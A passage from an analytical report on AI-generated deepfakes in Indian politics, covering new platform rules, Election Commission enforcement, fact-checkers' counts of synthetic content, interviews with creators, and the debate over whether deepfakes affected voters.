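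Platforms must act on a government or court order within three hours, down from 36. Companies that offer AI tools must try to stop users from making unlawful fakes, including deceptive portrayals of people. Lawful synthetic content needs a prominent label and permanent metadata linking it to the tool that produced it. Platforms with more than 5 million users in India must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label synthetic content.

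Unlike the open letter, these rules are binding. A large platform that knowingly allows violations fails its duty of care and risks losing its protection from liability. But the duties apply only to platforms, not to the parties that commission or post a fake.

They are also hardest to apply on WhatsApp, which campaigns favour. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company can't read them in transit. One proposed solution is to check each file on the user's phone against a database of banned material. Meghna Bal, of the technology policy institute Esya Centre, told Outlook Business in 2023 that it was unclear how this could work for deepfakes. A newly made video would have no match. Bal also warned that detection tools work less well as picture quality drops, a problem for clips forwarded many times.

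The shorter deadline also carries a risk, because it gives platforms little time to question a removal order. Authorities can order the removal of content they consider illegal under any Indian law, the German broadcaster DW reports. Critics of the draft, whose concerns Waghre summarises, feared that vague standards would encourage platforms to remove too much. Quraishi's warning about ruling parties also applies, since a government could use the same power against a convincing forgery or an opponent's satire.

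In August 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, defended the changes in parliament. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports that he cited a two-hour deadline for complaints about impersonation or nudity, a portal that sends removal notices automatically, and several publicly backed projects to detect deepfakes. The article gives no figures for how many deepfakes platforms had removed or labelled. Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT rules* reports that the ministry has also proposed a stricter label that would stay visible throughout a video. That would help viewers who start watching partway through.

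### The state elections of 2026 and the warnings about 2027

The first large test came in spring 2026, when Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry elected new assemblies. The Commission again required advance approval of political advertisements. According to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026), the order applied to individuals and outside organisations as well as parties, so a campaign couldn't avoid it by having a supporter place its advertisements.

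Enforcement increased from 2024, at least by the Commission's own count. In a press note that April, the Election Commission of India (2026) said officials had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links since 15 March. That figure covers breaches of the Model Code, posts that might disturb public order and "false narratives" about the voting process, so it isn't a count of deepfakes. It also combines removals and police cases with clarifications and rebuttals, which may have left the original post online. The total doesn't show how many posts came from parties.

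Including false narratives about voting was awkward because the Commission was judging claims about its own work while the opposition was accusing it of bias. ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026) reports that at a July conference for more than 260 of the Commission's media officers, Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi warned of deepfakes eroding trust in institutions.

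Some synthetic media caused little alarm. In September 2026 a video of Kerala's chief minister, V. D. Satheesan, dancing with electricity workers during a power shortage reportedly passed 10 million views. The creator had labelled it as AI-generated, and Satheesan joked about dancing better than a famous film star. Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026) cites the case to show that India still has no single law on copying a person's face, voice and movements without permission.

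*Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) quotes unnamed intelligence officials who expect more political deepfakes in 2027, when seven states are due to vote. They predict 100 to 150 videos a day, up from a usual five to ten, and believe the aim would be to overwhelm fact-checkers so that some fakes go unchallenged. They worry most about rural voters, whom campaigns can reach through WhatsApp forwards and cloned-voice calls.

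The tactic is plausible, since making another fake now costs far less than checking one. But the officials gave no basis for their numbers. They blamed "anti-national elements" inside and outside the country, though the Telangana clip and the Maharashtra recordings came from the official accounts of national parties.

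## How was the reporting received, and did later evidence bear it out?

Al Jazeera's investigation seems to have drawn little published response. In *Deepfakes Become Politics as Usual*, the newsletter The Batch added its own opinion that synthetic media could help politicians speak to voters in many languages, but warned that unscrupulous parties could use it to spread misinformation. It favored rules for political deepfakes and said that requiring campaigns to identify AI-generated messages "would be a good start". Nothing connects the Election Commission's later advisory on labels to the newsletter or to Al Jazeera.

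The online magazine Screenshot used Al Jazeera's reporting on the deepfake of M. Karunanidhi, the dead DMK leader. Mboup (2024), in *AI used to resurrect dead Indian politician M. Karunanidhi ahead of elections*, quotes its maker, Senthil Nayagam, telling Al Jazeera that "you can attribute some statements to a particular person" and so give them more value. Mboup doesn't say which Al Jazeera article the remark came from. The dates in Mboup's article are also inconsistent, since it places the book launch at which Karunanidhi "spoke" in January 2023, eight months before what it calls his first AI appearance.

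A brief search found no scholarly paper citing the investigation and no correction or reply from a party. Parties had little reason to reply to the consultant's remark, which accused none of them by name.

### The claim of a profound effect on voters

The later essay in Al Jazeera Journalism Review makes a much bigger claim than either finding credited to the investigation. It describes a "deluge" of fakes and says that AI "profoundly affected voter perception and electoral integrity".

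Most of the essay's evidence is examples, such as the fake clips of film stars and dead Tamil leaders, which show that people made fakes but not how the fakes affected voters. The essay also cites a survey by the software company Adobe in which 86% of Indians worried that misinformation and deepfakes could undermine future elections, but people can worry about fakes without having seen one. Its section on psychology describes how voters tend to believe what suits them and take mental shortcuts when overloaded. This is a reason to think a fake could persuade voters, but it applies equally to a false caption.

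The essay's most distinctive case is a covert operation by STOIC, an Israeli campaign firm. OpenAI found that the firm had generated comments and articles criticising the BJP and promoting Congress. The essay gives no figure for how many Indian voters read them. It also doesn't compare people who encountered AI fakes with similar people who didn't, so its claim about voters is unsupported.

One problem is that the essay conflates three quantities. Prevalence is the share of circulating material that involves AI. Reach is the number of people who saw or heard it. The effect on votes is the number of people who voted differently, or stayed at home, because of it. One convincing clip could reach millions while barely changing prevalence. A birthday greeting in a candidate's cloned voice could also reach millions without changing anyone's vote.

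### How common was synthetic media?

The best-known measurement of the prevalence of AI-generated content predates the campaign. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* used data that about 400 villagers in central and northern India donated from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. The groups held over a million items, and the paper focused on about 2,000 that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023.

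Manual inspection identified fewer than a dozen of these items as AI-generated. They included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and a lip-synced video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Garimella concluded that AI was not a major tool of electoral influence in India. The BJP already had people to produce content and a huge WhatsApp network to distribute it, so it didn't need a cheaper way to produce content.

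The study has serious limits, some of which Garimella acknowledges. The villagers were volunteers, not a random sample, and the data stopped before the November 2023 state elections. Inspectors could also have missed AI-written text, which is hard to recognise. Most importantly for India's campaign, a study of viral messages in WhatsApp groups can't detect phone calls or videos made for a single voter. Garimella argues that anything truly widespread would have appeared in the data. That is reasonable for Hindi content in the villages he studied, but much less so for a Tamil audio clip.

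Garimella gave a later estimate as the election was ending, telling the news site Context that "maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated" (*'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, 2024). The article doesn't describe the sample behind this figure, so it is best read as an informed impression.

Fact-checkers also found that AI played a small part. Jacob (2024), in *2024 Elections Report*, analysed 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published in English, Hindi and Bangla. Only 12 involved AI, while 111 dealt with old or unrelated footage and pictures. BOOM classed nine of the AI cases as voice clones and three as deepfakes. One of the three deepfakes made the Muslim politician Asaduddin Owaisi seem to recite a Hindu hymn when he had really been talking about beef exports.

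Logically Facts (2024) likewise found that edited videos, old footage and other cheapfakes were the most common forms among 224 items it debunked. Alt News' *2024 the year when misinformation shaped elections* reports only "a handful" of AI cases during the campaign. The article says Alt News staff did not find that deepfakes had a major impact on the result, but it describes no attempt to measure their impact.

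The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which Indian fact-checkers and media organisations run together, opened a WhatsApp tipline for suspicious audio and video in March 2024. If at least three detection tools suggested AI, the unit sent the file to outside experts. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024), by the unit's head, says the tipline received hundreds of different files, with fewer deepfakes than videos altered with synthetic audio. These files can't show how common AI was overall, because the unit asked specifically for material people suspected was AI.

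The number of deepfakes fell furthest short of expectations at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, where Mayank Vatsa's department had built a detection tool. Vatsa told Rebelo (2024), writing for BOOM's investigations section, Decode, that he had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes in three months but got 800 to 1,000. He attributed the shortfall to the cost of building good voice and lip-sync models for Hindi and other Indian languages.

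All these counts depend on someone noticing a fake and being able to prove it. Alt News published nothing on the BJP's Maharashtra recordings because its staff could not authenticate the audio without detection tools, which they considered unreliable. A tally of its fact-checks would leave out one of the most serious suspected cases.

After the general election, AI's share of the content BOOM debunked more than doubled in a year, according to Chowdhury (2026) in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*.

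| Source | What it counted | Period | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella | About 2,000 viral WhatsApp items | August to October 2023 | Under 0.6% |
| Project Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking effort, in Gupta and Mathews | Election stories it reviewed | 2024 general election | 2% |
| Jacob | 258 election fact-checks by BOOM | March to May 2024 | 4.7% |
| Chowdhury | BOOM's fact-checks on all subjects | 2024 | 8.35% |
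| Chowdhury | 1,067 BOOM fact-checks on all subjects | 2025 | 20.5% |

Only Garimella's figure is a share of messages in circulation. The others are shares of what fact-checkers chose to examine, which excludes ordinary messages such as holiday greetings.

### Why reach and votes are harder to measure

Even estimating how common misleading content is on private messaging apps is difficult, because outsiders can't draw a random sample of encrypted messages. Researchers have to rely on donated data, tiplines or large groups that anyone can join. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 13% of images in large public groups during India's 2019 election were false or misleading. Closed family groups may be quite different. The paper also notes that much content reaches tiplines before it appears in data from public groups,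 so researchers who rely on those groups can see it late.

Reach is easier to measure on public platforms than in private messages and calls. Days before Delhi voted in May 2024, someone posted a fake phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. One post on X had more than 91,600 views when Rebelo reported on it. WhatsApp has no public view count, and its "forwarded many times" label doesn't show how many people opened a message. Few of the reported 50 million voice-clone calls would appear in fact-checkers' tallies, because fact-checkers hear a private call only if somebody records it and passes it on.

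To measure an effect on votes, researchers need a comparison. A campaign could, for example, send AI calls to a randomly chosen half of its list and then survey both halves about whether and how they voted. The ballot is secret, so the researchers would have to trust people's answers or compare results across polling stations. None of the studies and fact-checking reports above made such a comparison. Rebelo concluded that the variety of synthetic content had made its influence hard to determine, and that only a longer study could determine it.

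The election result doesn't show whether AI affected the vote either. The BJP lost its majority despite its enthusiasm for AI, but it might have done better or worse without the technology.

### What the creators wanted

*Generative Propaganda* examined why people used AI. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between 3 and 21 June 2024, including creators (such as consultants, influencers and advertisers), journalists, lawyers and fact-checkers. The creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and they often made their use of AI obvious. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real, which didn't matter to those who agreed with the message.

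The researchers sort portrayals of politicians in two ways. A portrayal is obvious if viewers can tell from a label or its style that it involves AI, and hidden if they can't. It is promotional if it flatters the person shown, and derogatory if it attacks or mocks them. The table gives the researchers' names for the four combinations and applies them to cases from Indian campaigns.

| | Obvious | Hidden |
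|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fakes": the video of Modi dancing; Karunanidhi's speeches after his death | "Auth fakes": authorised calls in a candidate's cloned voice that voters took for the real person |
| **Derogatory** | "Deep roasts": AAP's film parody of BJP leaders; a Congress music video that put Modi's face on the singer of a song called "Thief" | "Deep fakes": Rahul Gandhi's supposed resignation; the Maharashtra recordings, if the analyses are right |

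The researchers' definition of "deepfake" is much narrower than the one used in this report. Deepfakes could be rare under their definition even in an election with tens of millions of voice-clone calls.

Some cases don't fit the scheme well. The endorsement calls in Modi's cloned voice were promotional and hidden, but he is not known to have authorised them. The Jayalalithaa clip flattered her while attacking the DMK. A message can also be obvious to one person and hidden from another, as it was for the resort owner who missed the disclosure in Rathore's call. The Telangana clip belongs with the "deep fakes" only if its makers used AI.

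The creators gave practical reasons for their openness. Several feared defamation cases or arrest, and Balram Vishwakarma, who ran a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said he would lose work if clients caught him doing something shady. Divyendra Singh Jadoun began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry. Fact-checkers told the researchers that misuse of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs had fallen when it introduced a fee of $1 a month, which tied users to an identifiable account.

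These interviews are good evidence that some creators saw advantages in being open, but weaker evidence of how often others deceived people. The researchers found participants through existing contacts and referrals, and most were experts or members of an elite. People who fear prosecution for deception also have a reason not to admit to it, even anonymously, though one Telangana consultant did so to Outlook Business.

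The study also found uses of AI that a search for fake videos would miss. One influencer described using ChatGPT to vary the captions in paid hashtag campaigns, because fact-checkers recognise a campaign when hundreds of accounts post the same words. Other creators tailored videos to the caste and occupation of their audience. Daepp and colleagues worry more about these uses than about realistic fakes, because using AI this way lets a small team produce more propaganda with less chance of detection.

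### The dispute over harm

Just after the election, Schneier and Shukla wrote in Schneier on Security that campaigns had mostly used AI constructively, to connect with voters. They acknowledged that some of Modi's campaign rhetoric put Muslims at risk and that AI tools had helped convey it, but they attributed the harm to the rhetoric itself. They also called the parties' targeted AI content "largely successful" but gave no evidence that it won votes.

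Their essay uses many of the same examples as the one in Al Jazeera Journalism Review, including the two dead Tamil leaders and the dancing Modi, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Neither essay counts helpful and harmful uses of AI, so the disagreement comes largely from how the writers interpret the same examples.

Waghre accepts that synthetic media made up little of the misinformation in 2024. In his view, this was because parties lacked good enough tools and the capacity to use them, rather than because of restraint, as their later conduct shows. Vatsa's account of weak Indian-language models supports him, as does the rise in BOOM's figures after the tools improved. But those figures cover every subject, from religious festivals to foreign wars. Alt News' *Year in review* counts 39 AI-generated videos and images that the site checked in 2025, only 10 of which included political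 parties.

*Generative Propaganda* instead argues that fear of the law and of losing work kept many creators from deceiving people. The two accounts may describe different groups, since a vendor with a known name has clients to lose, while the BJP faced no known penalty for the Maharashtra recordings. Jadoun told Rebelo that he stopped taking political work after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for. He also said that parties no longer needed companies for such requests, since anyone could clone ten voices for less than five dollars. If he is right, vendors who refused this work did little to stop parties from getting it done.

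Too much alarm about deepfakes can also do harm. Pratik Sinha of Alt News complained to Context that social media companies had put their money into debunking deepfakes when ordinary fakes were the larger problem. Context found a mislabelled video of Congress president Mallikarjun Kharge still on X with 43,000 views and no warning, even though fact-checkers had already debunked it.

DiResta (2026), who studied online propaganda at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues in *Democracy vs Deepfakes* that people predict catastrophe before each election and then, when it doesn't arrive, decide that deepfakes don't matter. She thinks both reactions pay too much attention to the technology and too little to whether people trust their institutions and sources of information.

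This fits the Indian evidence better than either extreme, although trust is even harder to measure than prevalence. Garimella told Context that fact-checkers had already examined 40% of the viral content still being forwarded on WhatsApp. Better deepfake detection would do little about that, because the people forwarding the messages either hadn't seen the existing corrections or weren't persuaded by them.
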